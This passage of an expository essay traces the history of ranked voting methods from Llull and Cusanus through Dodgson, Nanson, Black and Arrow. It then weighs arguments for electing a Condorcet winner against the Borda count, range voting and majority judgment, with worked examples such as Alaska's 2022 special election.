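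Hägele and Pukelsheim disagree. They point out that Llull uses the Catalan word *veus* both for the electors' votes and for the points a candidate wins, and that the electors write down only who won each contest, so there are no votes to add. Colomer (2013) also concludes in *Ramon Llull* that Llull never proposed a rank count. In *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, McLean, Lorrey and Colomer accept that the tract's meaning seems clear from its own text, but allow that Llull may have had Borda's rule in mind in the novel.

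Natana more likely meant to count contests than to add up votes. She says that each candidate's votes will appear in the cells, which gives some support to adding votes. But that would have been unfair in her election, because candidates don't vote in their own contests. Five electors judge a contest between two electors, six judge one between an elector and an outsider, and all seven judge the one between the two outsiders. An elector could therefore collect at most 6 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 42 votes, and an outsider 7 × 6 + 7 = 49. Counting contests gives every candidate eight chances to score.

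By 1299 Llull had dropped most of the contests. In his new procedure, two candidates stand up, the others choose between them, and the winner faces the next candidate, so nine candidates need only eight votes. A Condorcet winner still wins, since they win every contest they enter, but in a cycle the order of voting decides the result. On the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, whoever enters last wins. The procedure also hides the cycle, because it leaves out one of the three contests. McLean and colleagues infer that Llull had never noticed cycles, though he may just have wanted a quicker election.

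### Cusanus's slips of paper

Nicholas of Cusa, or Cusanus (1401–1464), was a German churchman and mathematician who probably copied out the only surviving manuscript of Llull's 1299 paper. He proposed a quite different method for electing the Holy Roman Emperor in *De concordantia catholica*, which he wrote during the Council of Basel in the early 1430s. If there are ten candidates, each elector gets ten slips with one name on each. He writes 1 on the slip of the least suitable candidate, 2 on the next, and so on up to 10 for the best. The electors use the same ink and similar pens so that nobody can recognise their writing, and they throw the slips into a bag. A priest reads them out, a teller adds up the numbers, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Cusanus had described what is now called the Borda count about 350 years before Borda's memoir.

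McLean and London think Cusanus understood Llull's pairwise scheme and deliberately rejected it. Cusanus claimed that his own method took account of every comparison an elector could make between candidates, and that nobody would find a better one.

McLean and colleagues link the two methods to two ideas of what voting is for. Llull believed that one candidate was the best in God's eyes and that voters were fallible judges of which one. In 1299 he wanted them to vote openly, so that anyone who chose badly would be disgraced before people they had to live with. Cusanus was writing about princes with rival interests who met once and distrusted one another, and he wanted a secret ballot to prevent corrupt bargains. In his setting an election looks more like a way of balancing interests than a search for the truth.

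The contrast fits the two settings better than it fits what the men wrote. Cusanus also has his electors swear to choose the person their conscience judges best, and he describes the result as a collective judgement. Neither idea of voting leads to one particular method. Condorcet treated votes as judgements and compared pairs, while Laplace treated rankings as evidence of merit and arrived at a points system. Secrecy does little to protect such a system. It makes a bargain hard to check, but a prince can still put his favourite's strongest rival last, as members of the French Institute later did.

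### Dodgson at Christ Church

Charles Dodgson (1832–1898), who wrote the Alice books as Lewis Carroll, was a mathematician at Christ Church, Oxford. In December 1873 the college was about to elect new members, and in less than a week he wrote a pamphlet on how to choose them. Much of the pamphlet, *A discussion of the various methods of elections*, consists of examples in which the usual methods fail. In one, plurality elects a candidate whom seven of the eleven electors rank last, the fault Borda had complained of.

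Another example shows how far Dodgson's view then was from Condorcet's. Six of eleven electors rank b first and a second, while the other five rank a first and b last. Since b beats every rival by 6 to 5, b is the Condorcet winner, but Dodgson had no doubt that a should be elected. He recommended marks of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four candidates, under which a scores 27 and b scores 18. He also wanted voters to rank "no election" as if it were a candidate.

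The college tried Dodgson's method of marks immediately. According to McLean's *Voting* (2019), Becker got 48 marks and Baynes 47, but Baynes won a direct vote between the two and the college elected him. Dodgson had now seen his method rank a candidate first even though a majority preferred the runner-up.

In 1874 the college had to agree on a new belfry, and opinion was split several ways. Just before a five-hour meeting, Dodgson issued *Suggestions As to the Best Method of Taking Votes*. He had previously advised starting with marks, but now proposed voting on every pair of options first and using marks only if those votes produced no clear winner.

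Dodgson wrote his last pamphlet on the subject in 1876, with no urgent vote ahead. Under its rules, a candidate with more than half the first places wins at once, so b would now win the election that he had wanted to give to a. If nobody has that many, the voters look for a candidate who beats every other. If there is none, the majorities are "cyclical", and the chairman tells the meeting how many votes would have to change for each candidate to beat all the others. The voters then try again, and if the cycle persists, they elect nobody.

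In *A method of taking votes* Dodgson uses this example of a cycle:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 4 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |
| 2 | c | a | b |

In an example with 11 voters, a beats b by 6 to 5, b beats c by 6 to 5, and c beats a by 7 to 4. Dodgson thought c had the strongest claim, although a method that eliminates whoever has the fewest first places removes c and then elects a. To beat everyone, b or c would need only one voter to swap two neighbouring candidates in their ranking, while a would need two such swaps. Theorists now call electing the candidate who needs the fewest swaps "Dodgson's rule", but Dodgson offered the number of swaps only as information for the voters, and in this example b and c tie.

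Black later found that nobody had cut the pages of Borda's memoir in the Christ Church library, or some of the pages in the university library's copy of Condorcet's Essay. McLean concludes that Dodgson knew nothing of either man's work. The uncut pages prove only that Dodgson hadn't read those copies, and he could have learned about Condorcet from Todhunter's history of 1865. Dodgson's pamphlets are better evidence for McLean's conclusion. In 1873 he wrote that he couldn't say whether his method was new, and over the next two years he changed his mind about it as he ran into difficulties that the French had already described.

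The pamphlets had little effect outside the college. Dodgson wrote them tersely, for his colleagues. He had also quarrelled bitterly with the head of the college over the belfry.

### Nanson's method

Edward Nanson (1850–1936) left Cambridge in 1875 to become professor of mathematics at Melbourne. He read a long paper on elections to the Royal Society of Victoria on 12 October 1882. An extract in *Parliamentary boundaries (Ireland)* includes his "fundamental condition", that a method must not be able to produce a result contrary to the wishes of the majority. He took this to require the election of any candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others.

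Nanson satisfied Condorcet's condition by using Borda's points to eliminate candidates rather than to choose the winner directly. Voters rank the candidates, and the tellers add up each candidate's points. The tellers then eliminate everyone at or below the average, recalculate the points for those who remain, and repeat until one candidate is left.

In *Method Proposed* he proves that this can't eliminate a Condorcet winner from a field of three. Suppose there are 2N voters, of whom N + p prefer A to B and N + q prefer A to C. A's Borda count is the sum of these votes, 2N + p + q. Each voter casts one vote in each of the three pairs, so the three candidates' counts total 6N and average 2N. If A beats both rivals, p and q are positive, so A is above the average and survives the first count. A then wins any second count, because a majority prefers A to whoever is left.

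Nanson extends the method to larger fields in *Cases of More than Three Candidates*, and the same reasoning applies. A Condorcet winner takes more than half the votes in every contest and so, as explained earlier, scores above the average Borda count in a field of any size. Removing other candidates doesn't change the votes in the remaining contests, so the argument holds in every round. At least one candidate is always at or below the average and is eliminated, so the field shrinks until only the Condorcet winner remains.

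The method elects D in the 15-voter election that caused so much trouble for Condorcet's deletion rule, where D narrowly beats every rival while A, B and C form a cycle. The Borda counts are 24 for B and D and 21 for A and C, with an average of 22.5. The method eliminates A and C because they fall below the average, and D then beats B by 8 to 7. Borda's method alone would leave B and D tied.

When three candidates form a cycle and the majorities are all different, Nanson's method picks the same winner as Condorcet's instruction to ignore the smallest majority. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and A's majority over B is the smallest. B beats C by more than B loses to A, so B's Borda score is above average. A beats B by less than A loses to C, so A's score is below average and A is eliminated. B then wins, either as the only candidate left or by beating C.

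Nanson's method uses Borda's arithmetic but elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. On the 81 ballots that Condorcet used against Borda, only C falls below the average of 81 points. Once C is eliminated, A beats B by a single vote. McLean reports that the universities of Melbourne and Adelaide used the method for some committees before abandoning it. Reformers still propose variants.

### Black and the voter in the middle

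Duncan Black (1908–1991), a Scottish economist, wanted to know when a committee could be sure of having a Condorcet winner. In 1948 he published an answer for cases where the options lie along a line, such as amounts of money or positions from left to right. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Black proved that if every voter's preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner.

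Suppose that five members of a committee are choosing a budget of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 thousand pounds.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| 2 | 20, 10, 30, 40, 50 |
| 3 | 30, 40, 50, 20, 10 |
| 4 | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |
| 5 | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

The five voters' favourite budgets, in order, are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 50, so voter 3 is the median. Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer 30 to anything larger, and voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer it to anything smaller. The budget of 30 therefore beats each alternative by 3 to 2, although 50 would win under plurality with two first places. The same proof works for any odd number of voters, because against an option on one side of the median, the median voter and everyone whose favourite is on the other side form a majority.

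The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB don't contradict the theorem, because they can't all be single-peaked. On a line of three candidates, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but each of A, B and C is last on one of these ballots.

McLean applies the idea to a debate in the Roman Senate that Pliny the Younger described in about 105. The senators had to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a man found dead. Pliny's side, which favoured acquittal, was the largest but not a majority, and he got the Senate to choose among all three options at once. The leader of those who wanted execution then took his supporters over to banishment, which won. If the senators' preferences were single-peaked, banishment was the Condorcet winner.

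Black's theorem guarantees that a Condorcet winner exists, but the Borda count can still elect a different candidate. If A, B and C are placed on a line in that order, the three ABC and two BCA voters from earlier all have single-peaked preferences. The median voter's favourite, A, is the Condorcet winner, yet the Borda count elects B.

In *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), Black added a history of the subject and reprinted Dodgson's pamphlets. He also proposed a compromise that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner if there isn't. Dodgson had put the two methods in the same order in 1874. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, Black's rule elects B, who has 69 points against 58 for A and 53 for C. Borda's supporters gain from the compromise only when there is no Condorcet winner, so on the 81 ballots, where the two sides disagree, it elects A.

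Black saw little use for Condorcet's probabilities in ordinary elections. McLean and colleagues quote his remark that in such an election "the probability of the correctness of a voter's opinion" has no definite meaning. He kept the pairwise comparisons but treated votes as preferences, so readers could now take an interest in the Condorcet winner without accepting Condorcet's theory of judgement.

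### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow (1921–2017), an American economist, asked a more general question in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He wanted to know whether any rule could turn the voters' rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. In the form now usual, the conditions are these:

- **Order.** Whatever the voters' rankings, the rule produces a consistent collective ranking, in which ties are allowed.
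- **Unanimity.** If every voter ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two.
- **No dictator.** No single voter's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all four.

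The Borda count fails the independence condition but meets the other three. In the same five-voter example, moving C to the bottom of the two BCA ballots reverses the Borda ranking of A and B, although no voter has changed their mind about those two.

Pairwise majority satisfies independence, because it ranks A against B using only how voters rank those two. It also respects unanimity and has no dictator. But it doesn't always produce a ranking, because the majorities can form a cycle. Nanson's method and Black's rule avoid this problem by using points. If we extend them to rank all the candidates, Arrow's theorem implies that they must violate independence as well.

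The theorem therefore doesn't decide between Borda and Condorcet, but Black's result partly exempts pairwise majority voting from it. If an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences along the same line, pairwise majorities always form a consistent order, and all four conditions hold. The Borda count can still violate independence under this restriction, because the ballots in the earlier example were single-peaked both before and after the change, with B in the middle.

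Several earlier writers anticipated Arrow's independence condition. Condorcet objected to irrelevant comparisons in 1788, and Daunou repeated the objection in 1801. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory*, the American mathematician Edward Huntington showed in 1938 that under methods like Borda's, adding a candidate who is nobody's favourite can change the winner. Arrow's condition is slightly different, as it keeps the candidates fixed and changes the rankings. McLean reports that when Arrow saw a draft translation of Condorcet's 1788 text in 1990, he was surprised that Condorcet had anticipated him by almost 200 years, but pointed out that Condorcet hadn't stated the condition formally. In 1951 Arrow had not connected the majority cycle with Condorcet either, and thought Nanson was the first to point it out.

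### How the terms became standard

Condorcet had no special name for a candidate who beats every rival, and neither did Dodgson or Nanson. Black used "Condorcet criterion" in his 1958 book and contrasted it with a "Borda criterion". "Condorcet winner" came into general use later, mainly in the 1970s, though its first appearance is harder to date. In 1977 Fishburn published a survey of "Condorcet social choice functions", meaning methods that elect such a candidate whenever there is one.

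These names became standard before most voting theorists had heard of the medieval texts. McLean and colleagues argue that the Borda count should be named after Cusanus, though they concede it may be too late to change the name. Llull has a similar claim to the pairwise method. But nobody has found a description of a majority cycle earlier than Condorcet's.

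## Why a candidate who beats every rival is thought to deserve the win

Condorcet wanted to elect the candidate who beats every rival because he thought that candidate was probably the best. After Black, many theorists treated votes as preferences instead of judgements, so they needed reasons for electing this candidate that don't depend on voters being right. Their main arguments appeal to majority rule, to the complaint a majority could make about any other winner, to the idea that losing candidates shouldn't affect the result, and to voters' incentives to vote honestly.

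### Majority rule beyond two candidates

Hardly anyone disputes that a majority should decide between two candidates. The American mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that with two candidates majority rule is the only method that meets three conditions:

- **Anonymity.** If two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
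- **Neutrality.** If the two candidates exchange places on every ballot, they exchange places in the result.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If a candidate wins or ties, and one voter then switches to that candidate, the candidate wins outright.

To see why, suppose five voters prefer A, four prefer B, and some method elects B. Anonymity and neutrality then require the method to elect A when five prefer B and four prefer A. But the first election becomes the second if one of A's supporters switches to B. B was already winning and has gained a vote, so positive responsiveness requires B to win the second election, which contradicts A's win. The same argument rules out a tie at 5 to 4, and it works for larger majorities if more voters switch.

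Positive responsiveness is the condition theorists question most, because it lets a single vote break any tie. A method that declares a tie unless one side leads by more than two votes is anonymous and neutral but not positively responsive. A committee that can postpone its decision might reasonably prefer such a method, though it is less useful to an electorate that has to fill a post.

The harder problem is that the Borda count, plurality and pairwise voting are all the same method with two candidates, so someone who accepts May's conditions for two candidates can favour any of these methods for three. Dasgupta and Maskin think May's theorem is of limited interest because of this equivalence (*Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, 2020). Grossi states the theorem as one about plurality. *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with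 multiple candidates* (2023) applies the name "majority rule" to presidential elections in Mexico, Iceland and South Korea, where a candidate can win with less than half the votes.

Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, looked for a further condition that would single out the Condorcet winner. They note that every scoring rule that gives each place more points than the next one down meets May's conditions for any number of candidates. All these rules go wrong in the same way, as an example of Fishburn's with seven voters demonstrates:

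| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 1 | C | B | A |

B beats both A and C head to head by 4 to 3. If a first place is worth 1 point, a second place s and a last place 0, A scores 3 + 3s and B scores 3 + 2s, so A wins whenever a second place is worth anything. But if C withdraws, B wins by 4 to 3, so the result depends on whether a losing candidate runs.

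Horan and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the result stay the same when losing candidates drop out. They call this Nash independence, after a condition in John Nash's theory of bargaining. They then prove that, among elections with a Condorcet winner and no tied rankings, electing the Condorcet winner is the only method that meets this condition and suitably extended versions of May's three.

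The central step of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the method elects X alone, although C is the Condorcet winner. By Nash independence, X must still win if everyone except X and C drops out. But a majority prefers C to X, so by May's theorem C must win. The rest of the proof deals with ties.

Horan and colleagues also consider elections that have no Condorcet winner but would have one if a single voter moved one candidate up. No method that also covers these elections can meet all four conditions, except in the smallest electorates.

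The proof relies heavily on Nash independence because it applies majority rule only after removing all but two candidates. Supporters of the Borda count accept majority rule between two candidates but deny that the result settles who should win when there are more, so an appeal to majority rule alone can't refute the Borda count.

### A complaint from the majority

Another argument is that if the Condorcet winner is elected, no majority can name one candidate they would all rather have. If anyone else is elected, a majority can name the Condorcet winner.

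Somebody has to fill the post, so voters who object to the winner have to name a replacement. This requirement matters because a majority may well dislike even the Condorcet winner. On the ballots ADBC, BDCA and CDAB, D beats every rival, but all three voters would rather have somebody else. Each wants a different replacement, and the other two voters prefer D to that candidate. If A wins instead, the second and third voters can both ask for D.

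In a cycle, however, every outcome meets this complaint. If it were enough to make a result illegitimate, nobody could legitimately win.

Defenders can reply that some complaints are weaker than others. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, the largest complaint against B comes from the 33 voters who prefer A, while the largest against A comes from 35 voters and the largest against C from 42. Minimax elects B for this reason. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, describe the minimax winner as the candidate closest to beating everybody, meaning the one who would need the fewest extra voters to do so. B would need seven more voters who rank B first, A would need 11 who rank A first, and C 25 who rank C first.

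Once the size of a complaint matters, a supporter of Borda can ask why only the largest one should count. On the 81 ballots that Condorcet used against Borda, if A wins, 40 voters would rather have B and 21 would rather have C, for a total of 61 complaints. If B wins, 41 would rather have A and 12 would rather have C, for a total of 53. The Borda winner always has the smallest total, because a candidate's Borda score is the number of votes it gets across all pairs, and each complaint is a vote it didn't get. A defender of Condorcet can object that the total counts some people twice. The 61 complaints against A come from only 50 voters, because the 11 who rank A last complain once for B and once for C, though only one of the two candidates could replace A.

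Considering only the largest complaint against each candidate can also give a bad result. In the 15-voter election used earlier to explain Daunou's rule, D loses to each of A, B and C by 8 to 7. A, B and C form a cycle with larger majorities, so D's worst defeat is the smallest, and minimax elects D, the Condorcet loser. *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington 2018) recommends minimax and argues that this fault can be disregarded, but electing a Condorcet loser is hard to reconcile with an argument that began from what majorities would reject.

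### Candidates with no chance of winning

The clearest modern illustration of Condorcet's objection to irrelevant comparisons comes from the economist H. P. Young. His example has 100 voters and six candidates. Each cell gives the number of voters who rank the row's candidate above the column's.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 51 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 285 |
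| b | 49 | – | 68 | 56 | 52 | 58 | 283 |
| c | 46 | 32 | – | 70 | 66 | 75 | 289 |
| d | 42 | 44 | 30 | – | 41 | 64 | 221 |
| e | 40 | 48 | 34 | 59 | – | 34 | 215 |
| f | 38 | 42 | 25 | 36 | 66 | – | 207 |

Candidate a beats every rival in pairwise votes, but c wins the Borda count. Candidates d, e and f each lose to a, b and c. If d, e and f drop out, b wins the Borda count with 117, followed by a with 105 and c, the former winner, with 78. If c then drops out as well, a beats b by 51 to 49. Although no voter changed their ranking of the candidates, the Borda count elected three different people as the field shrank, while pairwise voting elects a every time.

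Against d, e and f, candidate c wins a total of 211 votes, while a wins 180 and b wins 166. A supporter of Borda regards these votes as evidence of c's merit, which we lose if we ignore the weaker candidates. But the same voters also compared c directly with the two serious rivals, and they prefer a to c by 54 to 46 and b to c by 68 to 32. Electing c lets the indirect evidence outweigh the direct evidence, and the amount of indirect evidence depends on how many weak candidates happen to stand.

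Losing candidates can sometimes change the result of pairwise voting too. A Condorcet winner still wins if any rivals withdraw, or if new candidates enter and lose to the winner. But an entrant who beats the winner and loses to another candidate creates a cycle. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, A would beat B if C stayed out, but minimax elects B when C runs.

Holliday and Pacuit define a spoiler more narrowly. Under their rule, A must still win with C in the race if A would win without C, A beats C in a two-way vote, and C doesn't win. This excludes the 60-voter cycle because C beats A there, which is itself a reason for A to lose. The Borda count breaks even this weaker rule. With three ABC and two BCA ballots, A would win if C withdrew, and A beats C by 3 to 2, yet B wins the Borda count.

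They add two requirements to May's conditions: a slightly weaker form of the spoiler rule, and a condition that an extra ballot ranking the winner first must not make the winner lose. Together with two technical conditions, these imply that any method for three candidates must choose among the minimax winners, and so must elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. With three candidates, the spoiler rule is weaker than the Condorcet criterion, so the theorem doesn't simply assume its conclusion. A committed supporter of Borda will still reject the rule, because it treats C's place on the ballots as irrelevant to the choice between A and B.

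### Where honesty is the best tactic

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can manipulate any reasonable method of counting rankings if there are three or more candidates and voters may rank them in any order. But in elections that have a Condorcet winner, pairwise voting resists manipulation better than other methods.

Suppose candidate C beats every rival head-to-head, and a group of voters all prefer Y to C. They already rank Y above C, so changing their ballots can't gain Y any votes against C. Everyone in the majority that prefers C to Y is outside the group, so C still beats Y whatever the group does, and Y can't become the Condorcet winner.

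In *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, Campbell and Kelly (2003) call this a folk theorem and prove a much less obvious converse. They assume an odd number of voters, at least three candidates and no tied rankings, and consider only elections with a Condorcet winner. If every candidate can win some election, no single voter always gets their way, and no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then the method must elect the Condorcet winner.

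The theorem requires an odd number of voters. With two voters, a Condorcet winner exists only when both rank the same candidate first. A method that always elected the first voter's second choice would then give neither voter a reason to lie. Campbell and Kelly (2016), in *Correction to “A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule”*, repaired an error in their proof and noted that the theorem fails for even numbers. They had already shown that if the method must also treat voters alike and candidates alike, the result holds for at least three voters and four candidates, whether the number of voters is odd or even. Powers and Wells (2023), in *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, settled the case they had left open, with three candidates and a number of voters divisible by four.

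Dasgupta and Maskin restrict the rankings that voters may hold rather than the elections that may occur. They assume an electorate so large that exact ties practically never happen. They look for a method that always produces a clear winner, never elects someone whom everybody ranks below another candidate, and treats all voters and candidates alike. The winner must also stay the same if losers drop out, and no group of voters may gain by lying. Pairwise majority voting meets all these conditions if and only if no three of the permitted rankings form a cycle, as ABC, BCA and CAB do. Whatever rankings are permitted, no other method meets them all.

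A supporter of Borda can reject this second theorem because it assumes that dropping losers never changes the result. Campbell and Kelly's theorem is harder to reject because it doesn't make that assumption. The Borda count fails their test in the earlier election with three ABC and two BAC ballots, where B's supporters can make B win by falsely ranking A last. A beats both rivals before and after the lie, so the theorem covers both elections.

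The weakness of both results is that real voters may submit any ranking, including one that creates a cycle. Edward Foley, a law professor, and Eric Maskin give an example in the Democracy Reform Primer Series' *Condorcet Voting*. In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives, Nick Begich, a moderate Republican, beat both the Democrat Mary Peltola and the Republican Sarah Palin in head-to-head comparisons, but Peltola won under the state's instant-runoff method. Foley and Maskin suppose that 12 per cent of voters, who all prefer Peltola to Begich and Begich to Palin, rank Begich last instead.

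| | Ballots as cast | After the false rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 46–43 | 46–43 |
| Peltola against Palin | 49–45 | 49–45 |
| Begich against Palin | 53.5–33.5 | 41.5–45.5 |
| Borda points for Begich | 211.5 | 199.5 |
| Borda points for Peltola | 200.5 | 200.5 |
| Borda points for Palin | 188 | 200 |

Contest results are percentages of all voters, some of whom ranked only one candidate, and points are per hundred voters. The false rankings create a cycle, and Peltola wins under both the Borda count and Black's rule. But under either method, the plan works only if between 11 and 12.5 per cent of voters take part. If fewer do, Begich still wins, and if more do, the plotters elect Palin, whom they like least. Minimax is easier to exploit here because Peltola wins whenever more than 11.5 per cent take part.

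Dasgupta and Maskin resolve false cycles by choosing at random from the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside the group. In the Alaskan example, each candidate would have a one-in-three chance. Dasgupta and Maskin make the strong assumption that any chance of a worse result will deter a voter. A voter who greatly prefers Peltola and sees little difference between Begich and Palin might gladly take the gamble.

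Foley and Maskin recommend a different rule for cycles. For each candidate, it counts the different rankings that put that candidate first, ignoring any ranking submitted by fewer than 4 per cent of voters, and it eliminates the candidate with the fewest. They expect a centrist's supporters to disagree about who comes second, while supporters of a candidate at either end mostly agree. In the example, the rule eliminates Palin, and then Begich beats Peltola and the plot fails. Foley and Maskin based the 4 per cent limit on elections in Alaska and Maine, so it may not suit other electorates.

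Even if this argument succeeded completely, it would be a reason to use pairwise voting, which isn't quite a reason to think that the Condorcet winner deserves to win. But if voters lie under every other method, nobody can be sure that those methods elect the candidates they are supposed to.

### Winning by a vote or two

A Condorcet winner may beat every rival by only one vote, as candidate b does in Dodgson's 1873 example, where each margin is 6 to 5. Electing b gives six voters their first choice and five their last, while electing candidate a gives every voter their first or second choice. It seems harsh to elect b on a one-vote majority.

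If only a and b were standing, however, the same 6 to 5 majority would elect b under every method discussed here, including Borda's. So the size of the majority can't be the whole objection. Someone who favours a has to explain why the six lose their right to decide when other candidates enter. The natural explanation is that we can see how much the five dislike b from how they rank the extra candidates, but then the objection is about strength of feeling.

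Electing someone other than the Condorcet winner does not avoid a narrow decision either. If a wins, five voters get their way over six. In Young's example, a beats b by only 51 to 49, but c leads a by only 4 points in the Borda count, where each could score up to 500.

Narrow majorities are more worrying when the same people always form them. If the same 51 per cent of voters agree at every election, pairwise voting gives the other 49 per cent no influence. Kondratev and Nesterov's comparison of methods shows that the Borda count lets a large minority block a candidate it detests. But it gives this power to any minority that ranks a candidate low enough, whether its members face a serious threat or are exaggerating.

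When some ballots are incomplete, a Condorcet winner can also beat a rival without the support of a majority of all voters. Begich beat Peltola by 46 per cent to 43, and the other 11 per cent of voters ranked only Palin, so he had a majority of those who expressed a preference between the two but not of all voters. The complaint that "a majority would rather have Begich" is therefore weaker in practice than in theory.

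### Few people's first choice

Begich also had the fewest first-choice votes in Alaska, with 28 per cent against 31 for Palin and 41 for Peltola. Many people find it odd to elect the candidate with the fewest enthusiastic supporters.

Foley and Maskin see this as an advantage because they think a divided electorate should have a compromise rather than one of two opposed extremes. In Black's theorem the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite, who may be few other people's first choice. To illustrate this, Foley and Maskin estimate how Rob Portman, a traditional Republican senator, would have done in Ohio's 2022 Senate election had he run instead of retiring. They guess that he would have had 16 per cent of first choices, far behind J. D. Vance and Tim Ryan, but would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40.

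But a ranking doesn't show how much a voter likes their second choice. Suppose 49 of 100 voters rank the candidates ACB, 49 rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. C beats both A and B by 51 to 49, though only two voters rank C first. C is an excellent compromise if A's and B's supporters all consider C nearly as good as their favourite. If they all consider C barely better than the candidate they hate, however, electing C gives 98 voters a winner they think little of.

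The Borda count also elects C, with 102 points to 100 for A and 98 for B, so the example doesn't favor it over the Condorcet criterion. In Alaska, too, Begich wins under both methods. First-place votes don't show how welcome a candidate is to other voters. A has 49 of them in the example, but 49 voters rank A last.

Foley and Maskin think American voters attach so much importance to first choices partly because plurality ballots record nothing else. They propose a ballot for three candidates on which voters mark only which candidate they prefer in each pair. This might make a winner like C look less strange, but it wouldn't show how much anybody likes C.

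### Strength of feeling

The remaining objection is that pairwise voting gives mild and strong preferences the same weight. If three voters slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B, A wins. A defender of majority rule can reply that each person is entitled to one vote, however strongly they feel. But if the three would hardly notice the difference and the two would suffer badly, many people would want the result to reflect that.

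Maskin (2025) argues in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it prevents a voting method from responding to strength of preference. He proposes a weaker condition that, together with some other conditions, leads to the Borda count. In their primer on Condorcet voting, he and Foley also grant that the Borda count takes account of strength of preference, but they recommend Condorcet voting, mainly because the Borda count is vulnerable to strategic voting.

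Borda's points may not measure how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. They do so only if voters who rank more candidates between A and B also tend to care more about the difference between them. In the example with 49 ACB and 49 BCA ballots, the points put C halfway between best and worst on each of these ballots, whether the voters think C is nearly ideal or nearly hopeless. The points may be a fair estimate when we know nothing else, as Laplace argued, but they can't distinguish these two cases, which matter most here.

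If intensity should count, it seems better to ask voters about it directly. In range voting, each voter grades every candidate, for instance from 1 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. In majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed, voters use words such as "excellent" and "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. Grades can show that a voter likes C nearly as much as A, which a ranking can't. Grades also don't have to change when another candidate enters.

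Suppose three voters give A an 8 and B a 7, while two give A a 2 and B a 10. B wins under range voting, by 41 to 28, but majority judgment would elect A, whose median grade is 8 against B's 7. Supporters of grades therefore disagree about whether two strong preferences should outweigh three weak ones. Adding the grades also assumes that one person's 10 means as much as another's, which can't be checked from the ballots.

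Dasgupta and Maskin repeat Arrow's reply that we can find out which of two candidates someone prefers by letting them choose, but we have no reliable way to find out how much they prefer one to the other. A voter whose honest grades for two candidates are 8 and 7 has an incentive to write 10 and 1 instead. If A's three supporters do this, A wins by 34 to 23. If B's supporters also use the extremes, A wins by 32 to 23. Every voter then gives their favorite 9 points more than the rival, so range voting between two candidates has the same winner as majority rule when everyone exaggerates this way.

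Dasgupta and Maskin prove a general version of this. If a method gives a clear winner and no group can ever gain by lying, then the result practically always depends only on rankings. Otherwise, some voters who share the same ranking could change the winner by altering only their grades. These voters would agree on which of the two results is better, and could get it by submitting the grades that produce it.

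Voters can also rank candidates insincerely, as the Alaskan example showed, so it matters how many of them it takes to change the result. Darlington constructs elections in which one candidate wins by 10 percentage points when everyone votes sincerely. One per cent of voters can overturn that result under range voting, and 1.4 per cent under majority judgment, without knowing how anyone else is voting. In the Alaskan case more than 11 per cent had to cooperate, although Begich led Peltola by only 3 points. These are chosen examples rather than typical elections, and some voters would grade honestly whatever they stood to gain.

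## Which winner is more likely to be the best candidate

Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, treated votes as fallible judgements, as Condorcet had, and derived a clear rule for ranking any number of candidates, which Condorcet had tried and failed to state. But under the same assumption, the single candidate most likely to be best is sometimes the Borda winner, even when another candidate beats every rival.

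### The ranking that agrees with the most votes

Young assumes that the candidates have a true order of merit, and that every order is equally likely before the vote. Each voter compares every pair and judges it correctly with probability p, which is above ½ and the same for all voters and all pairs. All judgements are independent, including those the same voter makes about different pairs.

Suppose 13 voters have the rankings 6 ABC, 5 BCA and 2 CAB. A beats B by 8 to 5, B beats C by 11 to 2, and C beats A by 7 to 6, which makes a cycle. With three pairs, the voters make 39 judgements. If the true order is ABC, the 8 votes for A over B, the 11 for B over C and the 6 for A over C are correct. That makes 25 correct judgements and 14 mistakes, and the probability of such a vote is proportional to p²⁵(1 − p)¹⁴. For a ranking that agrees with s of the votes, it is proportional to

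pˢ(1 − p)³⁹⁻ˢ.

Because p is larger than 1 − p, this grows with s. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that agrees with the most votes.

| Ranking | Votes in agreement, of 39 |
|---|---|
| ABC | 25 |
| BCA | 23 |
| BAC | 22 |
| CAB | 17 |
| ACB | 16 |
| CBA | 14 |

If p is 0.6, ABC is (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as likely as BCA. A different p would change that ratio but not the order of the table. The Borda count puts B first instead, with 16 points to A's 14 and C's 9.

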